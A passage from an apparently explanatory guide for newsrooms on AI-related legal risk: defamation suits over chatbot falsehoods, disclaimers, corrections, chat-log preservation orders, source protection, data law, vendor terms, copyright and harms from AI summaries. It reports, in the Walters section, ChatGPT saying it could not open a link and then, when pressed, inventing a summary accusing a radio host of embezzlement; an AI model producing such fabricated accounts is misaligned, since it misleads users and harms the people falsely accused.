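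A recent verdict in a case that didn't involve AI shows how much money can be at stake. In 2023 the *New York Times* relied on an anonymous source to report that Kai Spears, a college basketball player, was in a car involved in a fatal shooting. He wasn't there, and the newspaper corrected the story within days. On 20 August 2026, an Alabama jury awarded him $9.25 million, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026). The media commentator Dan Kennedy notes in *Kai Spears* that $7.5 million of this was punitive damages, and expects the *Times* to appeal.

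### Claims against AI companies

Most people who have sued over AI-generated falsehoods have sued the company that made the tool. These cases don't settle whether a newspaper would be liable, but the judges' reasoning shows which arguments a newspaper could use.

#### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist for the firearms site AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, an account of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full document, it replied that it could not open links, but after he tried repeatedly it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes, Riehl established that the accusation was false.

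Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, meaning that she decided the case for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT made things up, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the tool had just told him it couldn't read the document. He did not in fact believe the accusation.
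2. Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. The judge also found him a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he needed actual malice and fell further short.
3. He could recover no damages, having admitted that the statement had not harmed him.

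A newspaper can't use the first reason, because its readers haven't spent an hour watching the tool fail to open a document, and they buy the paper expecting facts. The warnings that protected OpenAI would count against a reporter who had seen them, because they show that the reporter knew the answer needed checking.

The second reason helps newsrooms a little. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a tool it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this argument would make the company liable however careful it was. By the same reasoning, a newspaper is not negligent simply because it uses AI. The test is the care that competent newsrooms normally take, and most written policies require a person to check the output. If a newspaper ignored its own policy, a claimant could cite that policy as the standard it failed to meet.

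The ruling is a limited guide because it comes from one trial court and Walters had conceded the point about harm. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the lawsuit "terrible" and doubted how much anyone could learn from it. He also noted that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. A small newspaper does not have that advantage.

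#### Claims with provable losses, or after a complaint

Unlike Walters, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric can point to lost business. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. The summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts and the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court. A newspaper that published the same statement would have risked liability for similar losses.

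The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to Fortune, he alleged that he had told Meta about the error and that the company let the falsehood spread for months before removing his name from the chatbot's written answers. Starbuck and Meta settled that August.

Starbuck then sued Google over statements from its Bard chatbot that included false accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case. She acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can now continue, but Google may still win.

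James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television drama, relies even more on having notified Google. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview said he was serving life for murdering three women, details that apparently belong to the man whose confession the FBI had sent him to obtain. He complained within days and received a private apology, but says false statements kept appearing until September 2026. As a limited public figure, he must prove actual malice, and he argues that Google's failure to act after his complaints shows it. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the revised complaint, which he filed on 14 October. Google had not yet responded.

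American courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, and an unchanged web page generally counts as a single publication. A newsroom's chatbot for readers writes a new answer each time, so if it repeats a falsehood after a complaint, the newsroom has arguably published it again, this time knowing it was false.

#### The Munich ruling

A court in Munich has gone furthest in holding an AI company responsible. When people searched for two local publishing companies, Google's AI Overviews linked the companies to scams and subscription traps. The judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026) granted most of the interim order the companies requested. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

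German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries that had to act only when someone reported an obvious violation. The judges found that an AI Overview is different because Google's system writes its own answer. One disputed summary opened with a "yes" to the suggestion that the company was known for dubious practices. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies the summary named. The court treated the statements as Google's own because Google had chosen to offer the tool and only Google could influence its algorithms.

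Google argued that readers could check the claims by following the links. The judges answered that a false statement isn't harmless just because readers could disprove it with further research. They relied on earlier rulings about people who read only a newspaper's front page. Under those rulings, a false headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. Because the rule comes from press cases, it applies directly to a newspaper's AI-written headlines and summaries.

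The court's point about control applies less well to a newspaper, because a paper using somebody else's model can't change the algorithm. But the paper does decide what appears on its own pages, which is a more ordinary reason to hold it responsible. The order is only an interim ruling, and Google announced that it would appeal, according to London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*.

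### Claims closer to publishing

No court seems to have ruled yet on a defamation claim over text that an established news publisher admitted AI had written, though three disputes come close.

In October 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried a story about an Irish broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The story ran with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known presenter who had nothing to do with the case. The text did not name him, but the photograph implied that he was the accused. The story came from the website BNN Breaking, where an employee told the *New York Times* that the site had used a chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report. Fanning sued both Microsoft and BNN in Ireland.

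Fanning's suit against Microsoft is a warning to publishers that automatically take in other people's stories. EU law exempts some online services from liability for material they only store. According to London Freelance Branch, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 16 June 2026 that a provider loses this exemption if it uses an algorithm to determine how and in what order it presents information. That case concerned pornographic websites and a navigation app, and judges will have to work out what it means for news portals.

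In April 2023, the German celebrity magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised the "first interview" with Michael Schumacher on its cover. The former racing driver has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had generated the answers, which the magazine disclosed only inside. The publisher, Funke, dismissed the editor, apologised and paid the family €200,000. The disclosure did little for Funke because readers could understand the cover without it. The claim didn't depend on the answers being insulting, because German law protects people from being quoted as saying things they didn't say. In 1973, Germany's constitutional court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented interview.

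In the third dispute, which arose in England, the *Daily Mail* published a confession in August 2025 by "Anna Melton" to taking cocaine at a child's birthday party. The real Anna Melton, a former journalist, had a husband in IT and young sons, like the woman in the article, and her own mother believed the story. Melton suspected that the article was AI-generated. The publisher denied this, but said it had made up both the name and the story. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026), an account by Melton's solicitor, explains that this did not help the publisher because of *Hulton v Jones* (1910). In that case, a barrister called Artemus Jones successfully sued for libel over a newspaper's comic character of that name, because reasonable readers took the character to be him and the publisher's intention was irrelevant.

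The *Mail* published an apology on 17 July 2026 and agreed to pay substantial damages and costs, according to *Libel Victory Against the Daily Mail* by Edwards Duthie Shamash, the claimant's law firm. Whoever wrote the confession, the case is relevant to AI-generated copy because AI tools tend to give invented people common names and ordinary jobs, which real people may share. If the *Mail* could not avoid liability by showing that it had invented Melton, a newspaper is unlikely to avoid it by showing that its software invented a person.

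### Whether a disclaimer helps

A line such as "This article was produced with AI and may contain errors" may not protect a newspaper. *Walters* seems to support using one, but the only reader in that case knew the tool's faults and disbelieved the answer, and readers of a news story are in a different position. The line may even help the claimant by showing that the newspaper knew of the risk and published without a check. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which Walters compared OpenAI to a gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". That comparison failed against OpenAI, but it would fit a newspaper that published an unchecked story under such a line rather well.

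Later cases give disclaimers less weight. In Keene's case, Google relied on its notice that AI "may include mistakes". According to Bot Mutiny, the judge let the claim proceed because the parties disputed whether the notice appeared at all. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the Munich court also found a disclaimer insufficient. The judgment itself is narrower, since it records that the disputed overviews contained no hint of unreliability. The case therefore did not test a prominent warning beside the text.

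A disclaimer is most likely to help against a defamation claim when it appears on a newsroom chatbot in the United States, accompanies every answer and is clearly understood by users. Even then, Inforrm, a British media law blog, points out that as people come to trust AI more, they are more likely to take its answers as fact despite any warning. There may be other good reasons to tell audiences that AI was involved, but doing so isn't a substitute for checking an accusation.

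### How corrections affect damages

In some American states, corrections can affect how much a newspaper pays in damages. Walters could not have won punitive damages in any event, because Georgia law requires the claimant to ask for a correction or retraction first and he hadn't. California goes further for news publications. The claimant has to demand a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement. If the publication prints a suitably prominent one within three weeks, the claimant can recover only provable financial losses.

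If Ellis sued a California newspaper that corrected its story in time, he could recover the $40,000 for the lost sponsorship but nothing for humiliation. If it ignored his demand, he could claim both, plus punitive damages if he proved malice. Leaving a complaint unread for a month can therefore cost a newspaper more than the original mistake. Many states have a retraction law, but the deadlines and the publications covered vary, so an editor needs to know the rule before a demand arrives.

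Under an English procedure called an offer of amends, a newspaper offers in writing to correct the story, apologise and pay compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, a judge sets it, usually with a large discount for the apology. The discount is smaller if the offer is late or grudging. The *Mail*'s publisher made Melton an offer only after rejecting her complaint and a formal letter from her solicitors, by which time her legal costs had grown.

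In Germany, deleting the statement may not be enough to avoid a court order. Google told the Munich court that its search page no longer showed the disputed text, but the judges still issued the order. To avoid one, a publisher normally has to sign an undertaking not to repeat the statement and to pay a penalty if it does.

An apology can also create a new legal claim. In 2019 the Telegraph apologised to Melania Trump for false statements in a magazine article by Nina Burleigh, who then sued the newspaper over the apology (*Burleigh -v- Telegraph*, High Court of England and Wales, 2020). A newsroom that blames a freelancer or a software company for an error should therefore be able to prove that they were responsible.

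### Before publication

Send a story to a lawyer if an AI tool had any part in it and it contains one of these:

- an arrest, charge, conviction, investigation or lawsuit involving a person or company that readers could identify
- an accusation of dishonesty, abuse, sexual misconduct or dangerous incompetence at work
- a quotation in which someone admits wrongdoing or accuses somebody else of it
- a photograph of a real person beside an accusation, even if the text names nobody
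- an invented or changed name in a piece that readers will take as true
- a correction or apology about any of these, or a claim that someone has already complained about

A small newspaper without a lawyer can leave out an accusation until a reporter has seen the official document and spoken to the person accused.

For each of these claims, keep:

- the completed source record, including at least two details besides the name that match the person, such as date of birth and home town
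- a dated copy of the court or police document, with the relevant page marked
- the request for comment, with the time it went out and the full reply
- the tool's output, stored apart from the reporter's own notes
- any question an editor raised about the claim, and the answer
- every complaint, with the time it arrived and what the newsroom did about it

The newspaper should store legal advice in a separate file, because it can usually keep that advice confidential in a lawsuit, while the other side may be entitled to see its other records. The deadline for suing is normally one year from publication in England and between one and three years in most American states. The newspaper should keep its records until the longest applicable deadline has passed, and nobody should delete them once a complaint has arrived.

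## Confidential sources, personal data and copyright

Chat histories can help a newspaper defend itself against a defamation claim, but they can also identify its sources. A reporter who pastes a whistleblower's memo into a chatbot gives a copy to another company, which may keep it, train its models on it or have to produce it in court. The chatbot's output may also contain text under someone else's copyright.

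### Four questions before pasting anything

Before entering text into an AI tool, a journalist needs to know who will receive it, how long they will keep it, whether they will train a model on it, and who could be required to give it to a court. The answers depend more on the account than on the model, because a free account and a negotiated contract can provide the same model on different terms.

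| | Personal account | Enterprise contract | Model on the newsroom's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | The AI company, on terms the reporter accepted alone | The AI company, on terms the newsroom agreed | Nobody outside the newsroom |
| How long it stays there | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | As long as the newsroom's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days | As long as the newsroom chooses |
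| Whether it trains a model | Depends on a setting the user controls | Not by default | Only if the newsroom does the training |
| Who could have to produce it | The AI company or the reporter | The AI company or the newsroom | The newsroom |

The retention and training rows follow OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Other companies' terms differ. A newsroom can't undo training, because nobody can remove one memo from a model's parameters.

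Personal accounts are the hardest to control, because the newsroom can't see what a reporter has pasted into them or delete it when the reporter leaves. In CNTI's briefing, Claudia Báez describes Latin American journalists using their organisation's information in personal tools, some of which are free versions without meaningful data protection.

Some of OpenAI's business customers can get "zero data retention", under which the company does not log their prompts or the answers. This is better than deletion, because no stored copy exists for anyone to demand.

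Running a model locally avoids sending material to an outside company. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), which evaluated small language models for searching investigative documents, recommends treating the choice of model as an editorial decision and designing the system so that journalists can audit it. Small models make more mistakes on difficult tasks, but a reporter searching a leak can check each page the model finds. CNTI points out that only the largest and wealthiest organisations can build their own tools. Installing a ready-made model on a good desktop computer is much easier, though somebody still has to encrypt the disk and install updates. A newsroom can test whether a tool runs locally by disconnecting the computer from the network and seeing if the tool still works.

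### Why deleting a chat may not erase it

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. A reporter who deleted a chat from a personal account that June could reasonably have expected OpenAI to erase it within 30 days, but the order required the company to keep it.

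The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as software customers without zero data retention. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities. Team was a product for workgroups, so a newsroom can't assume that every plan with several seats counts as an enterprise contract.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the company kept the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like obscure news sites, but one belongs to the *Deccan Herald*, an established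 Indian daily.

OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chat logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that she had weighed users' privacy properly, given the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could use the material. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs dating from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

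Removing identifying details protects most users fairly well, but it protects a source less, because a memo about a three-person department can reveal its author even without a name.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The judge had not ruled on the main copyright claims by 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan expect judges to make similar preservation orders in other AI lawsuits.

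### When the newsroom's own chats are the evidence

OpenAI and Microsoft also asked for every prompt and answer from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that connects the Times's staff to OpenAI's models. Wang refused in September 2025, reasoning in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025) that the case concerned what the companies had done with the newspaper's articles, so what its employees typed into a chatbot was irrelevant. Reviewing the logs would also have cost nearly $1 million and taken three months, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025).

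A newsroom shouldn't read this as general protection for its prompts. In a defamation suit over a single article, the prompts used for that article would be directly relevant, and a lawyer could review them in an afternoon.

In the criminal case *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the government could read Bradley Heppner's chats with the public version of Claude. Heppner had used Claude after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the conversations when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Neither attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer, nor the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, protected them. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents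 Are Subject to Privilege Protections* explains that Rakoff ruled this way partly because Heppner had disclosed his lawyers' information to a public tool.

Other courts may decide differently. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that enterprise tools with confidentiality promises might get better treatment, and lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a ruling that protected work product made with AI. Until higher courts settle the matter, a reporter should keep a lawyer's advice about a story out of a personal AI account. Deleting his Claude chats from Anthropic's systems would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI found copies at his home.

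### Promises to sources and shield laws

A reporter who promises a source anonymity normally means that nobody outside the newsroom will learn the name. Uploading the name to an AI company's chatbot breaks that promise in the ordinary sense, even if no employee of the company reads it. Breaking a promise of anonymity can also have legal consequences. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a source pursue a claim against two newspapers that had named him despite their reporters' promises. A source whose details only passed through a chatbot would find it harder to prove harm, unless the details leaked.

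Shield laws let journalists refuse to identify a source in legal proceedings. Most American states have one, but the laws differ over who counts as a journalist and which material they cover. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court declined to give reporters a constitutional right to withhold sources from a grand jury, so protection in federal courts is weaker. In England, section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 bars a court from requiring disclosure unless disclosure is necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime.

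These laws work best when the journalist receives the demand and can object. If the text is on an AI company's servers, investigators can go to the company, which made no promise to the source and may have little reason to fight. In a similar case involving email, the US Justice Department obtained an order in January 2021 requiring Google, which ran the New York Times's email system, to hand over the email logs of four Times reporters. Google resisted, and its contract with the Times required it to give notice of such demands, but a reporter with a personal account has no such contract. The department later dropped the matter.

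*Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), an analysis of organisations' AI policies, found that only four of ten news organisations had explicit rules on sensitive data. One of them, the Swiss publisher Ringier, forbids staff to enter sensitive data about journalistic sources, employees, customers or other people into AI tools.

*Standards for AI in Journalism* (2025), from the Pakistani organisation Media Matters for Democracy, warns newsrooms against putting confidential interviews, unpublished investigations or whistleblower material into third-party systems, and tells them to use enterprise or self-hosted tools. These rules conflict slightly, because an enterprise tool usually runs on a third party's computers. When a source could lose a job or go to prison, it makes more sense to follow the stricter rule and keep the material off all third-party systems.

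Removing a source's name is rarely enough to hide their identity. A document's file properties may record who created it, and a transcript can identify a source through a job title, a meeting date or a favourite phrase. The reporter can ask the source beforehand whether an outside company may transcribe the interview. If the source says no, the reporter can type it up, which takes an afternoon for an hour of speech, or use a transcription program that runs on their own laptop, which takes minutes.

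### Personal data and Europe's journalism exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, and the United Kingdom has kept a similar law. Pasting a witness statement into a chatbot counts as processing it. The newspaper is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. An AI company that acts only on the newspaper's instructions is a processor and needs a contract that says so. If the company also trains its own models on the data, it becomes a controller for that purpose, and the newspaper has to justify sharing the data with it.

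If every GDPR rule applied in full to journalism, a minister under investigation could demand to see a reporter's file. Article 85 therefore requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism, and their scope varies. In Britain, a publisher can use the exemption only if it is working towards publication and reasonably believes both that publication would be in the public interest and that following the particular rule would be incompatible with journalism.

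The exemption helps much less with the choice of AI tool. British law still requires newspapers to keep personal data secure, as do Germany's media laws, which exempt journalists from most other data protection rules. A newspaper can investigate a hospital without the surgeon's permission, but it would struggle to defend uploading a patient's records to a free chatbot that trains on users' input. The upload may count as a data breach, which the newspaper would normally have to report to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

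A publisher's exemption also does not automatically cover its commercial deals. *Journalism as Data*, a legal analysis, argues that publishers should examine their position under the GDPR carefully before licensing their archives to AI companies, since old articles are full of personal data. The United States has no equivalent general federal law, so American newsrooms depend more on their contracts and promises.

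### What vendors' terms allow and what to negotiate

For *A nightmare to control* (2025), Piasecki and Helberger interviewed 12 lawyers, technologists and managers from media organisations and analysed the terms of 16 AI providers. According to CNTI's summary of the study, most contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. An editor could approve a tool because its developer promises not to train on customers' text, and the developer could later drop that promise without telling the newsroom. News organisations also have much less bargaining power than AI companies, and the study looks for ways to strengthen the position of smaller and local news organisations in particular.

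The law firm Bristows compared ten AI providers' terms in *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025) and found other problems. Eight providers could use customers' inputs to improve their services, and three could use them for any purpose. Eight required customers to guarantee that they had the rights to whatever they entered. A newspaper that uploads a leaked report can rarely give that guarantee honestly, because the copyright usually belongs to the organisation it was leaked from. The terms may have changed since the survey in January 2025, so editors should use the findings as a list of clauses to look for.

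*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists terms that a customer's contract with an AI provider should contain, including a ban on training with the customer's data, a right to audit the provider, control over subcontractors, and notice of any breach in time for the customer to meet its own deadline. It also advises customers to review their file on the provider whenever the model version changes.

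A newsroom also has reason to ask that the provider give notice before changing the terms, with a right to cancel. The provider should also tell the newsroom about any legal demand for its data while there is still time to object. A provider may be forbidden to reveal some of these legal demands, so even a good clause can't guarantee that the newsroom will hear about all of them.

A newspaper with 12 staff is unlikely to win these terms on its own. It can compare standard contracts, buy through a publishers' association that negotiates for many titles, or accept the standard terms and keep sensitive material out of the tool, which costs nothing.

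### When a tool returns somebody else's sentences

In January 2026 the *New York Times* published freelancer Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader noticed language and details similar to those in an earlier *Guardian* review by Christobel Kent. According to Tobitt, Preston said he had used an AI tool on a draft he had written, and that it had added the overlapping passages. He apologised, and the *Times* stopped working with him.

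Preston had asked for help with his own words, which feels safer than asking for a finished review. The tool had probably found the *Guardian* piece online, since the review was recent and a model's training text usually ends months before its release. A writer can catch copied text by comparing the drafts from before and after using the tool, then searching the web for each distinctive new phrase. Plagiarism software automates the search but can miss reworded passages.

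Plagiarism is presenting someone else's work as one's own, and it is a professional offence whether or not it breaks the law. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses something, so anyone can report the same facts in new words. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about newspaper cuttings, the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of only eleven words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A reviewer may quote the book under review, but that doesn't excuse copying another critic's sentences without credit. Accidental copying is still infringement, although the damages may be lower.

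OpenAI argues that copying of this kind is extremely rare. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October 2026 brief in which OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. The court has not ruled on the argument.

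Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure a journalist's risk. Most people who use ChatGPT aren't writing for publication, and a reviewer who asks for help with a new novel steers the tool towards the few articles about it. The count also covers only verbatim copying, while the Times acted over "similar" language.

### Who owns text and images made by AI

A newspaper may own no copyright in an article that AI wrote entirely. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author. The Office does recognize copyright in what people add. In 2023 it registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the author's arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual images,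 which the AI tool Midjourney had generated.

EU law similarly requires a work to be a person's own intellectual creation. Britain is unusual because its 1988 copyright act gives rights in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it. Courts have hardly tested that rule on generative AI, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

A contract that assigns AI output to the customer can't create copyright in it, because a vendor can transfer only rights that exist. The lack of copyright may not matter for a weather summary that is out of date by evening. It matters more for a series illustration or a syndicated column, which a rival could copy freely if no person had shaped it. Keeping the drafts helps because they show which parts a person wrote or rearranged.

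### What vendor indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to pay if somebody else sues the customer. Five of the ten providers in Bristows' survey made a copyright commitment about outputs, and four offered an indemnity covering the model itself. The commitments had exceptions, including claims caused by the customer's inputs, or by the customer ignoring instructions or switching off the provider's filters. Some also excluded modifications. If that includes changes to the output, a newsroom could lose its protection through ordinary editing, so a lawyer should check what the term covers.

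If the reporter pasted in the *Guardian* review and asked for something similar, the provider could refuse to pay because of that input. An indemnity can also exclude known risks, so a reporter who recognises a borrowed passage and leaves it in is probably unprotected. A copyright indemnity doesn't cover defamation, and no indemnity can restore a reputation damaged by plagiarism.

Liability caps can make a provider's indemnity almost worthless. Three providers limited their liability to 12 months' fees and one to €10,000. Under a 12-month cap, a newsroom that pays €25 a month for each of 15 staff could recover at most €4,500, unless the contract puts the indemnity outside the cap. Legal fees for answering the first few letters from a claimant could be as high.

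### What may go into which tool

The enterprise column assumes a contract that bars training and lets the newsroom control deletion.

| Material | Personal account | Enterprise contract | Model on the newsroom's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Usually yes, because it is already public; check the rights if another publisher owns it | Yes, because the newsroom controls the copy; the same check on rights applies | Yes, though a stronger online model may do the job better |
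| Interview recording | No, because it contains a voice and unpublished remarks that the newsroom could not later find or delete | Yes if the speaker is on the record; no if the newsroom promised anonymity, because the company would hold the voice | Yes, because the recording stays in the newsroom |
| Leaked document | No, because it may identify the source and investigators could get it from the company | No if it could identify a source, because the company may receive the legal demand; otherwise only after an editor and a lawyer agree | Yes, on an encrypted computer without a network connection, because any demand has to come to the newsroom |
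| Victim's details | No, because the upload may break data protection law and the newsroom can't reverse it | Only if the task needs them and the company is a processor; otherwise remove them first | Only if the task needs them, with access limited to the people on the story, because the duty to keep data secure still applies |

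## Tone, sensitive stories and harm to audiences

Keeping a victim's details out of an outside company's chatbot protects her privacy, but the published story can still hurt her family even if every sentence is true. A source record won't prevent that, because it covers facts and quotations but not tone, which is the attitude a text conveys through its wording, its order and what appears beside it.

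### Who can be harmed

A false statement about a medicine, a flood warning or a polling station can harm readers who act on it. Bereaved families and victims of crime already know the facts, so careless wording can hurt them as much as an error. Stereotypes harm the groups they describe, often by building up across many stories that each look acceptable. People who rely on a translation or a chatbot are especially at risk, because they may be unable to read the original and no editor sees the chatbot's answers.

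In August 2023 an apparently AI-generated travel article recommended visiting a food bank in Ottawa "on an empty stomach", according to Information Age's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article*. Microsoft blamed a combination of algorithms and human review. A fact-checker might have found nothing to correct, since Ottawa does have food banks, but anyone who had needed one would have noticed that the phrase was insensitive.

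Checking each claim against its source finds false statements, and a correction at least partly repairs them. Neither step deals with a true sentence that mocks or blames somebody. An editor has to read the text as the person it describes would, notice the sentence, and rewrite or remove it.

### Products that published without an editor

In 2023 Microsoft republished, under licence, a Guardian story about the death of Lilie James, a water polo instructor at a Sydney school. Microsoft's software placed an AI-generated poll beside the story, asking readers whether they thought she had died by murder, accident or suicide. The poll made no false claims, but it treated her death as a quiz that her family might see.

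Some readers assumed that the Guardian had written the poll and called for the reporter to be fired. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, reminded Microsoft that the company had already asked it not to apply experimental AI to Guardian journalism. Microsoft then switched off its polls on all news articles. A tool that automatically adds material to stories needs a list of excluded subjects, with deaths at the top. A publisher that licenses its articles can also put such restrictions in the contract, which is easier to enforce than a request.

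Apple's summaries of news alerts caused a different problem because some were wrong. In December 2024 some iPhone users received an alert, apparently from the BBC, falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Silicon UK's *Apple’s AI Produces False Headline About Darts Championship* describes two more false alerts drawn from genuine BBC headlines. One said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only won his semi-final. The other said Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, apparently after the software garbled a headline about a gay Brazilian player.

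The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not reply until January, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. During those weeks, the BBC's name and logo appeared beside false statements that it could not edit or withdraw.

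Apple brought the feature back in 2025 with iOS 26, its new phone software. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reproduces the red warning shown to users who turn it on, which says that it "may change the meaning of original headlines" and advises them to verify the information. Few are likely to follow that advice, because people read alerts to avoid opening the article. The summaries do seem to have improved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the return, though this is one person's experience.

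In March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, introduced Insights, a tool that adds AI-generated notes to the newspaper's opinion pieces. One note appeared on a column in which Gustavo Arellano argued that Anaheim should not forget its history with the Ku Klux Klan. The note described local accounts that present the 1920s Klan as a product of white Protestant culture "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Critics accused the newspaper of defending the Klan, and it removed the note within a day of the tool's launch.

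Arellano disagreed with the critics because he thought the note had correctly reported that some local histories play down the Klan, which was the point of his column, according to Michael Davis's account for the University of Technology Sydney (2025). Many news reports had left out the note's last four words. Managing editor Hector Becerra also said the note did not defend the Klan, but he acknowledged that its passive, backwards construction led people to misread it, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*.

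The note's position probably did as much damage as its grammar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it appeared under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", which presented a description of people who excuse the Klan as an alternative to the column. An editor could have fixed the sentence in a minute by starting with the criticism ("Some local histories play down the Klan's racism"), but no editor reviewed the notes before publication. Arellano also called two other notes on his column "wildly out of context", and those received far less attention.

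### How summaries change the emphasis

Those cases became famous because the results were shocking, but smaller shifts are more common, and researchers have begun to count them. In February and March 2026, Xia, Batorski and colleagues used the summary buttons in three web browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, to summarize 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets (*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, 2026). AI models then rated each article and each of the 41,331 summaries for emotions such as anger and fear.

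The summaries were mostly calmer than the articles. They reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in only 2% of those that did not. The difference was smaller for fear, which summaries reduced in 21% of the articles that expressed it and introduced in 12% of those that did not. For immigration stories, the rate of introduced fear (22%) was higher than the rate of reduced fear (17%), although a gap that size could be chance.

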